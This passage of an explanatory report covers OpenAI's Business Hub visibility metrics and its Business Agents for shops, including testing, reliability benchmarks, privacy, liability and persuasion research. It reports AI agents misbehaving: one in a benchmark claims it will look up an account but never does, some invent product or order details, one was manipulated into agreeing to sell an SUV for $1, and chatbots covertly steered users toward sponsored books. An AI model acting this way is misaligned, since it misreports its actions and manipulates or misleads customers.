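Suppose Tidewater's mentions drop from 690 to 500. Fewer people may be asking about dog toys because Christmas is over, or a competitor may have published a better guide that ChatGPT now cites instead. A model update may have made ChatGPT search the web less often, so that it still names Tidewater but no longer links to it. Or whoever maintains the shop's website may have blocked OpenAI's crawler by mistake. The chart would show the same drop in each case, even though the owner should fix a blocked crawler right away and can do nothing about a seasonal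 fall in demand.

The click-through rate can mislead in a different way, because it averages over people who want different things. Suppose Tidewater has the 690 mentions and 24 clicks from OpenAI's example. 190 of the mentions are in answers to people looking for a toy to buy, and 10% of those lead to a click. The other 500 are in answers to people asking how to wash a toy, and only 1% of those do.

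| | Mentions, first month | Clicks | Mentions, second month | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a toy | 190 | 19 | 190 | 19 |
| Washing a toy | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 690 | 24 | 1,190 | 29 |
| Click-through rate | | 3.5% | | 2.4% |

In the second month, twice as many people ask about washing. The overall rate falls by almost a third, although both groups behave as before and the shop gets five more clicks. An owner who saw only the bottom row might wrongly think there was a problem and pay someone to fix it.

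Discovery topics help a little with this. If "cleaning dog toys" suddenly appears among the top five, the owner can guess what happened. But a theme is much vaguer than a question, and the topics come only from conversations in which ChatGPT cited the company's site. The owner would probably learn more from conversations in which ChatGPT sent a customer to someone else, but those are not included.

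Privacy is a good reason to withhold at least some of this. A question to ChatGPT can run to a paragraph and include someone's town, budget and medical problems, whereas thousands of people may type the same three words into a search engine. Totals for rival companies would raise fewer privacy concerns, though the rivals might object.

Site owners had been asking for a fuller tool. Rijo describes a July 2025 essay by the search consultant Glenn Gabe, "The Case for ASC". Gabe wanted ChatGPT, its competitor Perplexity and other AI platforms to build an AI Search Console (ASC) for anyone who runs a website. The name refers to Google's Search Console, which shows the search terms that led people to a site. Before OpenAI's tool launched, Rijo judged that it covered only a small part of what Gabe had proposed.

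Gabe wanted to count "Impressions in AI answers based on a site's content being referenced or quoted." Rijo contrasted this with Kaziukėnas's description of the OpenAI tool, which seemed to count any appearance of a business. The definition in OpenAI's help article emphasizes the website, so it is much closer to Gabe's. The bigger remaining differences are that Business Hub is only for eligible, verified businesses rather than every site owner, and that it leaves out the questions.

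### How outside tracking tools estimate visibility

Companies that want to know how ChatGPT answers certain questions and which rivals it names can pay for a tracking tool. These tools send ChatGPT a list of questions at regular intervals and record its answers. They have no access to real conversations. HubSpot, a marketing software company, describes a tool that runs prompts relevant to a customer's business and records whether the brand appears, how prominently, and which competitors ChatGPT names instead.

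The result is usually a percentage. If Tidewater tracks 20 questions and the tool runs each one five times, it collects 100 answers. If the shop appears in 30 of them, its visibility is 30%.

Some of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the randomness in ChatGPT's answers. For 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 21% to 39%. The real interval is wider because five answers to one question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers to five different questions.

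Smaller samples are much less reliable. RecoRadar's October check of 15 local businesses used an average of six answers for each. If ChatGPT names a bakery in half of its answers, there is a 22% chance that the bakery will appear at most once or at least five times in a sample of six. A tracking report could therefore make the bakery look almost invisible one week and dominant the next, even if ChatGPT hadn't changed.

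Running the questions more often reduces this problem, but it can't fix a badly chosen list. The customer usually picks the questions. Webflow's *Prompt insights*, the help page for a website builder's tracking feature, advises customers to keep the list short and include early questions ("What is..."), comparisons and questions from people ready to choose. That is sensible for planning a website, but it doesn't produce a random sample of what people ask. Tidewater's owner might track "best machine-washable rope toy for puppies" and find the shop in four answers out of five, while most shoppers may be typing "my puppy is eating the sofa" and may never see Tidewater mentioned.

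Tools also typically ask their questions in a fresh conversation, whereas a real customer may already have told ChatGPT a lot, for example that their terrier is old and has bad teeth. ChatGPT can use those details to select which shops to name.

HubSpot, which sells a tool for tracking several AI services in one place, argues that companies need such a tool and that the platforms' own tools "only surface partial data". The point is fair, because Business Hub covers only ChatGPT, has no data on competitors and, for online businesses, doesn't count mentions without a link. An outside tool can track other AI services, competitors and unlinked mentions.

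Kaziukėnas suggested using the two together, since one has real totals and the other has the questions. A simple formula shows how this could work. A company's mentions $M$ depend on the number of relevant answers ChatGPT gives, $N$, and the share of those answers that link to the company's site, $s$:

$$M = N \times s$$

Business Hub supplies the number of mentions, $M$, and a tracking tool estimates $s$, the share of relevant answers that link to the business's site. If Tidewater has 690 mentions and the tool finds a link to its site in 30% of answers, then ChatGPT gave about 2,300 relevant answers that month. With a share of 21% to 39%, the number could be from about 1,800 to 3,300.

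That estimate depends on the list of questions, so its level is not very reliable, but changes are more informative. If mentions double over several months while the tracked share stays the same, more people are probably asking about dog toys, and Tidewater's marketing may have had little to do with it. If the tracked share doubles while mentions stay the same, the shop may be appearing more often in answers to questions that few people ask. In that case, an agency that promised to raise a client's visibility might prefer to show only its chart of the tracked share.

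The comparison works only if the tool counts the same thing as OpenAI. If ChatGPT names Tidewater in 30 answers out of 100 but links to it in only 12, the 12 is the number to compare with Business Hub. If the tool shows the shop named in a rising share of answers while the Hub shows falling mentions, the tool may still be accurate, because ChatGPT could be naming the shop more and linking to it less.

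### Publishers

Publishers have a different interest in these numbers. If ChatGPT recommends a product and cites only a magazine's review, the magazine would get the mention under OpenAI's definition for online businesses, and the product's maker might get none.

It is unclear whether a publisher can claim a business profile. Eligibility depends partly on industry, and a magazine that sells subscriptions on its website could plausibly count as an online business. If publishers are eligible, the mention count would be fairly useful to them because it approximates how often ChatGPT uses their work.

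Businesses don't need a profile to appear in ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers* says that any public website can appear in ChatGPT search. A publisher that wants ChatGPT to summarize its articles has to allow OAI-SearchBot, the program that visits web pages for ChatGPT search. Site owners control this through robots.txt, a file of instructions for such programs.

Blocking the program doesn't always remove a page completely. OpenAI may still show the page's title and link in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, if it learns the address from another search provider or from links on other sites and the page seems relevant to a question. The publisher could then receive clicks from ChatGPT even though ChatGPT had not summarized the article.

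Clicks matter more to publishers than to most shops. A customer who reads about Tidewater in ChatGPT may buy a toy next week, but a magazine that depends on advertising earns nothing from a reader who never opens the page. In the figures Terrasi described, about 98% of conversations that included the publisher's most successful page led to no click. If the page earned $20 in advertising per thousand visits, an assumed but plausible rate, its 3,800 clicks would have brought in $76 that month.

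ChatGPT sends far more visitors to websites than any other AI service. Previsible's report covered 6.77 million visits from AI tools to 166 websites and apps, and Insites gives ChatGPT's share as 92.4%. Not all of the sites were publishers. The percentage also covers only visits from AI tools, so a newspaper could get nine tenths of its AI visitors from ChatGPT even if they were a tiny part of its readership.

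## How a Business Agent is built and answers shoppers

After claiming its profile, a company can correct its phone number, but it doesn't control what ChatGPT tells people about it. A Business Agent gives the company more influence, because the company supplies the facts and instructions that the agent uses to answer customers. A language model still writes each reply, so nobody at the company approves it before the customer reads it.

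### Building and testing an agent

According to Kanchwala, an eligible company first claims its profile and then builds, tests and launches its agent. Building the agent presumably doesn't involve training a new model, since agents of this kind usually run on an existing language model. When a customer asks such an agent a question, software adds the shop's instructions and relevant facts about the shop to the model's input, and the model uses them to write a reply.

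The builder starts from the company's website. Schwartz reported that Lily Ray, a search marketer, posted a screenshot of the builder soon after the launch. She wrote that it "pulls a lot of recommendations out of your website", which made setup "pretty low-effort". For Tidewater Pets, the invented dog-toy shop, the builder might suggest a description of the shop and a summary of its returns page. The owner would need to check these suggestions.

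Checking takes longer if pages on the website disagree. Tidewater's returns page may give customers 30 days while an old Christmas page still gives them 60. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test of how well a developer can write the rules for an online retailer's support agent, deliberately includes this problem. The developer receives old case transcripts, emails and copies of web pages, some of which disagree. A few rules aren't in any document, and only the retailer's simulated head of support knows them. A small shop probably has unwritten rules too. If Tidewater's owner always replaces a toy that falls apart in its first week but has never written this down, the agent can't tell customers about it.

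The agent also needs information about the shop's products, including prices and stock, and about its policies, such as delivery and returns. The product information may come from the same feed or store connection that the shop uses for its profile.

The company then sets guidelines for how the agent should use these facts, within OpenAI's own rules for agents. Tidewater's might include these:

- Ask how big the dog is before recommending a size.
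- Don't promise a delivery date.
- If the catalog doesn't contain the answer, admit it and give the shop's email address.

Guidelines for agents with access to customers' accounts have to be stricter. A retail policy in *TRACER* (2026), a study of how agents find the right software tool for a job, requires the agent to identify a customer before giving out order details, but not before answering general questions about products. The agent must transfer the customer to a person if, and only if, it can't handle the request. It is unclear whether a Business Agent can transfer a chat to a shop's staff, so Tidewater's agent may only be able to give out contact details.

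Language models usually follow such instructions, but not always, so the owner should test the agent before launching it. The most useful test questions are probably those the shop's information doesn't answer, because the model may make up an answer. The owner should also ask each question several times. An agent that gets a question wrong one time in five will still answer it correctly three times in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

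Testing a Business Agent before launch matters more than it would on a shop's own website, because OpenAI doesn't show businesses their customers' chats. Tidewater's owner can't find mistakes later by reading what the agent told people.

A shop on Shopify can take a shorter route:

1. Connect the store, either from Business Hub or from Shopify's admin pages.
2. Review the information that Business Hub imports.
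3. Build the agent, test it and launch it.

The connection saves the owner from typing in products, but the shop must still be eligible for an agent.

Shopify merchants may also have a second set of facts to maintain. Shopify moved its own knowledge base for AI agents into its admin pages in October, according to *Shopify Moves AI Agent Knowledge Base Into Merchant Admin* (Southern, 2026). The knowledge base publishes a store's policies and contact details by default, and some merchants who used an earlier app have to re-enter their facts. It is unclear whether Business Agents use this knowledge base, so a merchant who changes the returns period should check both the knowledge base and the Business Agent.

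### From ChatGPT's answer to the agent's chat

Shoppers open the agent's chat with the "Start chat" button on the company's profile. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test that also lets shoppers open the chat through ads.

Constantin reports that ChatGPT labels this chat and keeps it separate from its own answers. Without the label, shoppers could have trouble telling the two apart, since both are text from a language model in the same app. The distinction matters because someone who has used ChatGPT for years may trust its advice more than a shop's.

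It is unclear whether the agent receives anything from the shopper's earlier conversation with ChatGPT. Suppose a shopper has told ChatGPT about an old terrier with bad teeth, a budget of $20 and a recent operation. If the agent received all this, it could recommend a toy right away, but the shopper might not want a shop's agent to know about the operation. Constantin reports that sharing personal data requires the user's explicit approval, so the agent probably starts without it and the shopper has to describe the terrier again.

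Similarly, if the shopper returns to ChatGPT and asks whether the toy is a good choice, ChatGPT may not have the agent's replies. The shopper can paste in the important ones.

### A conversation about two dog toys

In *ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles*, Lacsina gives the example of customers who are comparing products and ask about features, specifications or return policies. Suppose the terrier's owner is choosing between two of Tidewater's toys, a cotton rope and a rubber ring. Tidewater refunds unused toys within 30 days but not chewed ones.

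| What the shopper wants to know | Where the answer is | What a good reply would contain |
|---|---|---|
| How the toys differ | Catalog | The rope is 30 cm long, machine washable and costs $12. The ring is 12 cm across and costs $15. |
| Which is better for bad teeth | Only partly in the catalog | The materials, and an admission that the catalog doesn't give the ring's hardness |
| Whether an unused toy can go back | Returns policy | Yes, within 30 days |
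| Whether a toy can go back if the dog carried it around once | Returns policy, but the wording doesn't settle it | The rule as written, and the shop's email address |
| Where last week's order is | Tidewater's order system | That the agent can't look up orders, and how to contact the shop |

The comparison is the easiest part, because the catalog describes both products. The model might still add that the rope is "durable", because descriptions of dog toys often contain that word. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), which tests shopping agents, counts any product claim not supported by the catalog entry as an error, so "durable" would be an error even if the rope lasted for years.

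The question about teeth is more difficult because the model can produce a sensible-sounding answer without using the catalog. It was trained on a lot of text about dogs, much of which probably recommends soft toys for old ones. That general advice may be useful, but the agent shouldn't present it as a fact about Tidewater's ring, because if the ring is harder than most, the dog could lose a tooth chewing it.

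An agent may also need more information before it can answer. If a shopper asks which size to buy without mentioning the dog's weight, the agent should ask for it. The e-commerce evaluation scores both failing to ask for needed information and asking for information the shopper has already given, which wastes time.

The toy that the dog carried around once is neither clearly unused nor clearly chewed, so two honest employees might disagree about the refund. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests agents on returns like this. In one case, Amazon has warned a customer about making too many returns, and the customer now wants to return headphones, a charger and a laptop cover that arrived 11 days earlier. The customer says all three are in resalable condition. Reviewers select every outcome a customer-service agent might plausibly choose, since the policy may allow more than one.

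If Tidewater's agent promises a refund and the staff then refuse it, the customer will feel cheated. If the agent refuses, the shop may lose a sale the owner would have wanted to save. Referring the customer to the shop avoids both problems, but rewriting the policy to cover the case is better.

A Business Agent may not be able to answer a shopper who asks about an order placed last week. OpenAI describes agents that answer from a business's product and policy information, which doesn't seem to include order records. The agent could still give a reassuring reply, such as that the parcel is on its way, even though nothing in the catalog or returns policy would support it.

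If the shopper decides on the rope, the purchase happens on Tidewater's website, which has the current price.

### An agent speaks for one seller

Tidewater's agent works from Tidewater's catalog and follows its guidelines, so when a shopper asks for the best toy for a terrier, the agent will presumably recommend the best one Tidewater sells. If a competitor sells a softer toy for $8, the agent has no record of it, and Tidewater has no reason to provide one.

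ChatGPT's unpaid answers can compare several sellers and include a magazine's test or customer complaints, which Tidewater would be unlikely to give its agent. But ChatGPT may be using an old web page, while the agent may have this morning's stock level. The agent is probably the better source on how long Tidewater accepts returns, provided the owner has kept the agent's information current.

It therefore makes sense to use ChatGPT to choose between shops, then ask the shop's agent about details. The agent is a poor source on whether Tidewater is reliable or expensive, because its answer may be accurate but leave out every competitor.

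An agent can favor its shop without saying anything false. Tidewater might instruct its agent to suggest the $15 ring first when two toys suit a dog equally well, and the shopper wouldn't see that instruction. OpenAI forbids pressure tactics, but suggesting one product before another is a normal sales practice.

### The first public trials

The launch coverage used OpenAI's mock-up of a shop's profile with a chat button to show what an agent was supposed to look like. Chewy, the pet-supplies retailer, seems to be the only real business whose agent anyone had publicly tried by early December, in a trial Schwartz reported on 16 November.

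When Juozas Kaziukėnas asked Chewy's agent for dog toys, it replied that it had no live product catalog connected. The simplest explanation is that Chewy hadn't connected one yet. If so, a company can launch an agent that answers questions about its policies but can't help anyone choose a product. The catalog may also have been connected but temporarily unavailable, or the reply may have been wrong, since language models sometimes misdescribe the data and tools available to them.

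The reply didn't help someone shopping for a toy, but it was better than an invented list of products and prices. Chewy sells so many dog toys that a model could easily have produced plausible names from its training, and a customer might have noticed the mistake only after searching Chewy's website for a toy that didn't exist.

Schwartz couldn't reproduce what Kaziukėnas had seen, perhaps because OpenAI was then showing agents to only some users. ChatGPT may also have answered Schwartz differently.

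Ray's comment about easy setup is encouraging for small shops, but it is about the builder, not the quality of an agent's answers. Easy setup could even contribute to failures like Chewy's, because an owner who accepts the suggestions from the website in ten minutes might launch the agent without noticing that the catalog is missing.

### How reliable customer-service agents are

A single trial would be weak evidence even if it had gone well, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Researchers therefore give an agent the same task many times. A common measure is $\text{pass}^k$, the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate is

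$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts that all succeeded, and the denominator is the number of ways to pick any $k$ attempts. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 28/45, or 62%. The estimated chance that eight attempts all succeed is 1/45, or 2.2%.

*AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents with simulated users, uses this last example and interprets it as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is probably too low, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on independent attempts would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time ($0.8^8$). Ten attempts are too few to estimate this well, since nine successes instead of eight would raise the estimate from 2.2% to 20%.

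*Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. These are the results for two models in one of its settings.

| | Gemini | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed at least once | 19 | 17 |
| Tasks completed all eight times | 0 | 6 |
| Average chance that two attempts both succeed | 24.4% | 32.7% |

Gemini completed more of the tasks at least once, so it would look better in a demonstration where someone could retry after a failure. But it also failed every task at least once. A bank's customers would probably be better off with Opus, although it failed all eight attempts at eight of the tasks.

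Customers rarely ask for exactly the same thing, so it also helps to vary the details. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used 33 types of task in business software and made ten versions of each, with different records and values. An agent that worked by typing commands, using Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 78.7% of the time but completed all ten versions of only 40.6% of the task types.

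That large drop would have been even larger if every version of every task had been equally hard. The agent would then have completed all ten versions only about 9% of the time ($0.787^{10}$), so the failures must have been concentrated in certain types of task. If a shop agent's mistakes are concentrated in the same way, say in questions about sizes, the owner has a fair chance of finding them by asking ten different questions on each topic.

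The study also tested agents that used a set of ready-made software tools, which may be closer to how a shop's agent works. These agents did much worse. None of the four models tested completed all ten versions of any task type with these tools.

Some failures are hard to spot from the conversation alone. In a simulated chat from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a customer without a receipt wanted to return boots bought about nine months earlier. The store's policy required the agent to look up the account and check the purchase before refusing. The agent, which used the model Muse Glimmer 30B, said it would retrieve the account details and then wrote that it understood the delay was frustrating, but it never started the lookup.

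Muse Glimmer didn't use any of the store's software in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service chats, or 45.5%. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model of similar size, never had this problem, and the other models with comparable records had it in nine chats at most. The cause may have been the test's unusual method, which required a model to write a special text marker to start a lookup. Muse Glimmer might do much better with the standard method. But the chat shows why an owner testing an agent should check its answers against the catalog instead of judging whether they sound competent.

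These percentages don't apply directly to Business Agents. The banking and business-software tasks require an agent to complete several steps correctly, while a Business Agent mostly answers questions, which should be easier. OpenAI may also use a stronger model than some of those tested, and newer models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.6.

The tests also detect different mistakes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs 507 business tasks 20 times each and checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. That works well for an agent that issues refunds, but it would miss a washing instruction invented by an agent that only answers questions, because answering doesn't change the database. The e-commerce evaluation's method of comparing each claim with the catalog is more relevant to Tidewater.

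Simulated customers are another reason for caution. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a language model plays the customer and is told to write in plain sentences and answer only from the facts it is given. In one task, if the agent refuses a request, the customer swears a few times and then agrees to return everything for a refund to the original payment method. Real customers may misremember what they bought, send a blurry photo or leave.

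The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time does carry over. It appears in both banking and business software, with several models, and there is little reason to expect shop agents to avoid it. The size of the gap for Business Agents is unknown, because there seems to be no published test of them beyond the Chewy trial.

Such a test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could ask the agents of many different shops 400 questions with known answers and compare the replies with each shop's catalog and policies. If the questions were a fair sample, that would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points.

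## The rules for Business Agents and what happens to shoppers' data

A shop's owner writes the guidelines for its agent, but the agent also has to follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI controls who can read what shoppers type to the agent, and the shop can't read it.

### What agents may and may not do

OpenAI has one policy for business profiles and another for agents. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, an index of its legal documents, lists both. Constantin summarizes the main requirements for agents:

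- An agent must disclose that it is an AI.
- The prices it gives must be accurate.
- It can't use pressure tactics.
- It needs the shopper's explicit approval for a purchase or for sharing personal data.

A shop can easily break the rule on prices by accident. If Tidewater Pets, the invented dog-toy shop, is slow to update its product feed, its agent may quote a sale price after the sale has ended.

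What counts as pressure is less clear. Telling a shopper that only two rope toys are left is useful if true. Inventing the shortage presumably breaks the rule, as does telling the owner of an old dog that waiting would be cruel. An agent that mentions a real shortage in every reply is harder to judge.

According to Rijo, the agents policy also lists the categories of business that can have an agent. OpenAI's general rules exclude some online firms that would otherwise be eligible at launch. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect in their current form on 20 November, prohibit using its services for real-money gambling or illegal goods. They also prohibit tools that give tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. An online vet service could therefore have an agent that explains its prices, but it couldn't claim to be a vet or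 diagnose a dog on its own. An online insurer's agent couldn't refuse a claim without human review.

OpenAI's general rules forbid anyone to use its services to promote age-restricted goods to people under 18, encourage them to diet unhealthily or shame them about their bodies. A clothing shop's agent could break the rule on body shaming if a 15-year-old asked which size to order and it commented on their weight. It is unclear whether ChatGPT lets minors chat with Business Agents.

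### How OpenAI enforces the rules

Under its general policies, OpenAI monitors how people use its services. A business that breaks the rules may lose access or face other penalties, and it can appeal. It is unclear how this works for Business Agents, including whether OpenAI tests an agent before the business publishes it and what happens after a first offence.

OpenAI has published more about how it polices ads. According to OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), automated systems check the advertiser, the ad and the page it leads to before the ad can run, and pass some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI continues to monitor ads after approving them, and users can report them. Penalties range from showing an ad less often to closing the advertiser's account. A Sponsored Agent presumably goes through at least some of these checks because it is the destination of an ad, but a free agent may not.

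Agents are harder to review than ads because an agent writes a new reply for every customer, while an ad's text is fixed. Suppose an agent gives a false price in one chat out of 500. A reviewer who tries 20 chats has a 96% chance ($0.998^{20}$) of seeing no false prices, and would need about 1,500 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

OpenAI could do better by checking real chats, since they take place on its own service. For example, it could use a model to compare every price an agent quotes with the shop's feed. That would catch invented prices but miss prices that are out of date in the feed.

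### Who receives the data

Juozas Kaziukėnas saw a privacy notice when he opened Chewy's agent. According to the notice, which Schwartz quotes, the business couldn't see his chats or personal information, "just overall usage trends to help improve their AI agent." OpenAI hasn't said what the trends include. They may be totals and common topics, like the figures for unpaid answers in Business Hub.

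The table follows the owner of an old terrier from a question in ChatGPT to an order on Tidewater's website.

| Information | Tidewater's agent | OpenAI | Tidewater's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation with ChatGPT | Unclear, but probably not without approval | Yes | No |
| Messages to the agent | Yes | Yes | Only overall trends |
| A click through to the shop's website | Unclear | Yes | Yes, as a visit |
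| Name, address and order | Not from the website | Perhaps, if the shop reports its sales | Yes |

The shop therefore doesn't see what a shopper tells the agent. Nobody at Tidewater will find out that the terrier has had an operation, but they won't find out about a complaint over a broken toy either, and the shopper could easily wait a week for a response.

The notice describes what the business can see but doesn't limit how OpenAI uses the chat. ChatGPT normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI uses some conversations to train its models unless the user has turned this off. ChatGPT can also remember details from past conversations. It is unclear whether chats with Business Agents follow the same rules. If they do, a question to Tidewater's agent in November could affect what ChatGPT recommends in March.

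In January 2026, before it began showing ads, OpenAI promised that advertisers wouldn't see users' conversations and that users could turn off ad personalization. It also planned to keep ads away from accounts whose users were, or seemed to be, under 18. Neither the promises nor the plan settles whether OpenAI can use a chat with one shop's agent to choose which ads to show later. Such chats would be useful for choosing ads, because a person asking a shop about sizes and delivery is probably close to buying.

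When the shopper clicks through to Tidewater's website, the shop learns what any website learns about a visitor, such as the type of device, a rough location and the page opened. Links from ChatGPT often include a tag that identifies ChatGPT as the source. If the agent links to a page of toys for dogs recovering from surgery, the shop can also guess why the shopper came, even though it never saw the chat. If the shopper places an order, the shop also gets a name, an address and payment details, and from then on its own privacy policy matters more than OpenAI's.

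The shop may also send data to OpenAI. OpenAI has separate terms for "Conversion Tools". Advertisers generally use such tools to report purchases on their websites to the company that showed the ad. If Tidewater used them, OpenAI might learn that someone who had asked about the rubber ring later bought it.

### The cost of hiding chats from the shop

There are good reasons to keep these chats from businesses. A shop with the transcripts could pick out customers who seemed anxious or rich and treat them differently. If thousands of small shops had copies, some would probably store them carelessly.

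The disadvantage is that the shop can't read its agent's mistakes. Suppose Tidewater's agent has 2,000 chats a month and gives the wrong returns period in one out of every 200, which makes ten wrong promises a month. If the owner tests the agent with 50 questions about returns, there is a 78% chance that every answer will be right ($0.995^{50}$).

Some of the ten customers will complain when the shop refuses their refund, and the owner can then correct the problem. But if the agent wrongly tells people that the shop gives no refunds, they may buy elsewhere without telling the owner, so the mistakes that lose sales are likely to last longest.

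The British government's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* recommends that an experienced person regularly review AI-generated marketing and check "any public-facing information or statements made to customers". A business can't do this fully if it can't read what its agent told people. Business Agents aren't yet available to British shops.

Disputes are also harder to settle because the business can't see the agent's chats. If a customer sends Tidewater a screenshot in which the agent promises a refund, the owner has no transcript to compare it with, and screenshots are easy to fake. OpenAI has a procedure for civil subpoenas (legal demands for records), but nobody is likely to use it over a $15 toy, so the owner has to either trust the customer or refuse the refund.

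OpenAI could reduce these problems without showing the shop every chat. It could let shoppers send a chat to the business, which would fit OpenAI's rule on explicit approval. It could also check replies automatically and tell Tidewater, for example, that 12 replies last week gave a returns period that wasn't in its policy. The automatic check seems more useful because it would catch mistakes that customers don't notice.

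### Who is responsible for a wrong promise

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024. After the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, as a page the chatbot linked to made clear, and it refused to refund the difference.

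The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

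The decision came from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind American courts. Air Canada's chatbot was also on its own website, whereas a Business Agent runs inside ChatGPT. Tidewater could argue that OpenAI's software wrote the false promise in OpenAI's app, and that the shop had no way to read it.

That argument would probably be weak, because Tidewater chose to publish the agent, supplied its information and presented it to customers as the shop's own. It might help a little in a negligence case, where the question is whether the shop took reasonable care. An owner who had tested the agent and kept the returns policy up to date would be in a better position than one who had launched it after ten minutes of setup.

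How careful a business was matters less under American consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A false statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, even if the business didn't intend to mislead anyone. Customers can't sue under this Act themselves, so someone whose refund Tidewater refused would have to rely on a state's consumer law or on contract law.

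Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection rules can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement. The British guidance takes the same position: "if an AI agent does something illegal, you will be responsible."

However, a business doesn't have to honor everything its chatbot writes. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a large SUV for $1. The dealer didn't hand over the car, and a court probably wouldn't have forced it to, because any reasonable buyer would have known the offer wasn't serious. It's different if a chatbot tells a customer they have 60 days to return something when the policy allows 30, since many shops do allow 60 and the customer has no reason to doubt it.

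OpenAI's liability is less settled. A customer could argue that OpenAI's model made the false statement, and OpenAI would presumably reply that its terms make the business responsible. In practice, a customer who wants $15 back is better off asking the shop, which has the money.

### What state chatbot laws add

Several states have laws against passing off a chatbot as a person. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A clear disclosure avoids liability. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot that a reasonable person might take for a human. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of AI if a customer clearly asks.

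An agent that follows OpenAI's disclosure rule should usually satisfy all three laws. These laws don't help a shopper who knows the agent is an AI but believes a wrong answer about refunds.

California will require more from 1 January 2027, when businesses must try to connect a chatbot's customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). An agent that can only give out an email address might not be enough. If the rule covers shops as small as Tidewater, the owner will need a way to know when someone in a hidden chat asks for a person.

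### Experiments on chatbots that sell

OpenAI's rules rely heavily on labels and the ban on pressure. Persuasion experiments suggest that both may help shoppers less than one would hope.

Labeling a chatbot as a machine can greatly reduce sales in some settings. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. Without the disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as skilled salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by 79.7%.

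ChatGPT's users, by contrast, already know that they are talking to a machine, so the disclosure that the agent is an AI gives them almost no new information. The label is useful because it also identifies the agent as belonging to a shop.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that is closer to this. It asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books as "sponsored", and the chatbots, which ran on five leading models, tried to persuade people to pick them.

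With the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about what one would expect if sponsorship had no effect. With the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% did. Most people didn't notice the chatbot was steering them, and adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect.

The result doesn't apply directly to Business Agents. People choosing a book for a study may think less carefully than people spending their own money. The study's participants also had reason to expect neutral help from the chatbot, while someone who opens a chat with Tidewater should expect Tidewater to want a sale. That expectation may make shoppers more cautious than a small label beside a book does.

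But a shop has a similar incentive to steer people among its own products. Tidewater's ring costs $3 more than its rope. The chatbots shifted about 39 in every 100 customers to sponsored books. If Tidewater's agent shifted the same share from the rope to the ring, the shop would take in about $116 more from every hundred buyers.

The agent could do this without any pressure, for example by leaving out the fact that the rope is machine washable.

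Research on politics also suggests that how much a chatbot pressures people is a poor predictor of how much it persuades them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence. The techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

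If shopping works the same way, rules about accuracy matter more than the ban on pressure. These rules cover more than prices. OpenAI also prohibits merchants in its shopping features from misrepresenting a product's origin, condition or key characteristics. If that rule covers agents too, Tidewater's agent would break it by describing a hard rubber ring as soft.

Neither rule would stop an agent from using true statements to favor the ring. OpenAI could require agents to disclose any instruction to promote one product over another, but the book experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would help much. The "Sponsored" label in that experiment also disclosed a seller's interest, and most of the effect remained.

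## Paid placement, purchases and OpenAI's revenue

Shoppers can find a company with a Business Agent through ChatGPT's unpaid answers, or the company can pay OpenAI to send them. Rijo reports that at launch OpenAI let companies sponsor their agents, so that people who click a company's ChatGPT ad reach its agent. The free program therefore gives OpenAI potential customers for the advertising business it started only in February 2026.

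### How a free agent becomes an ad

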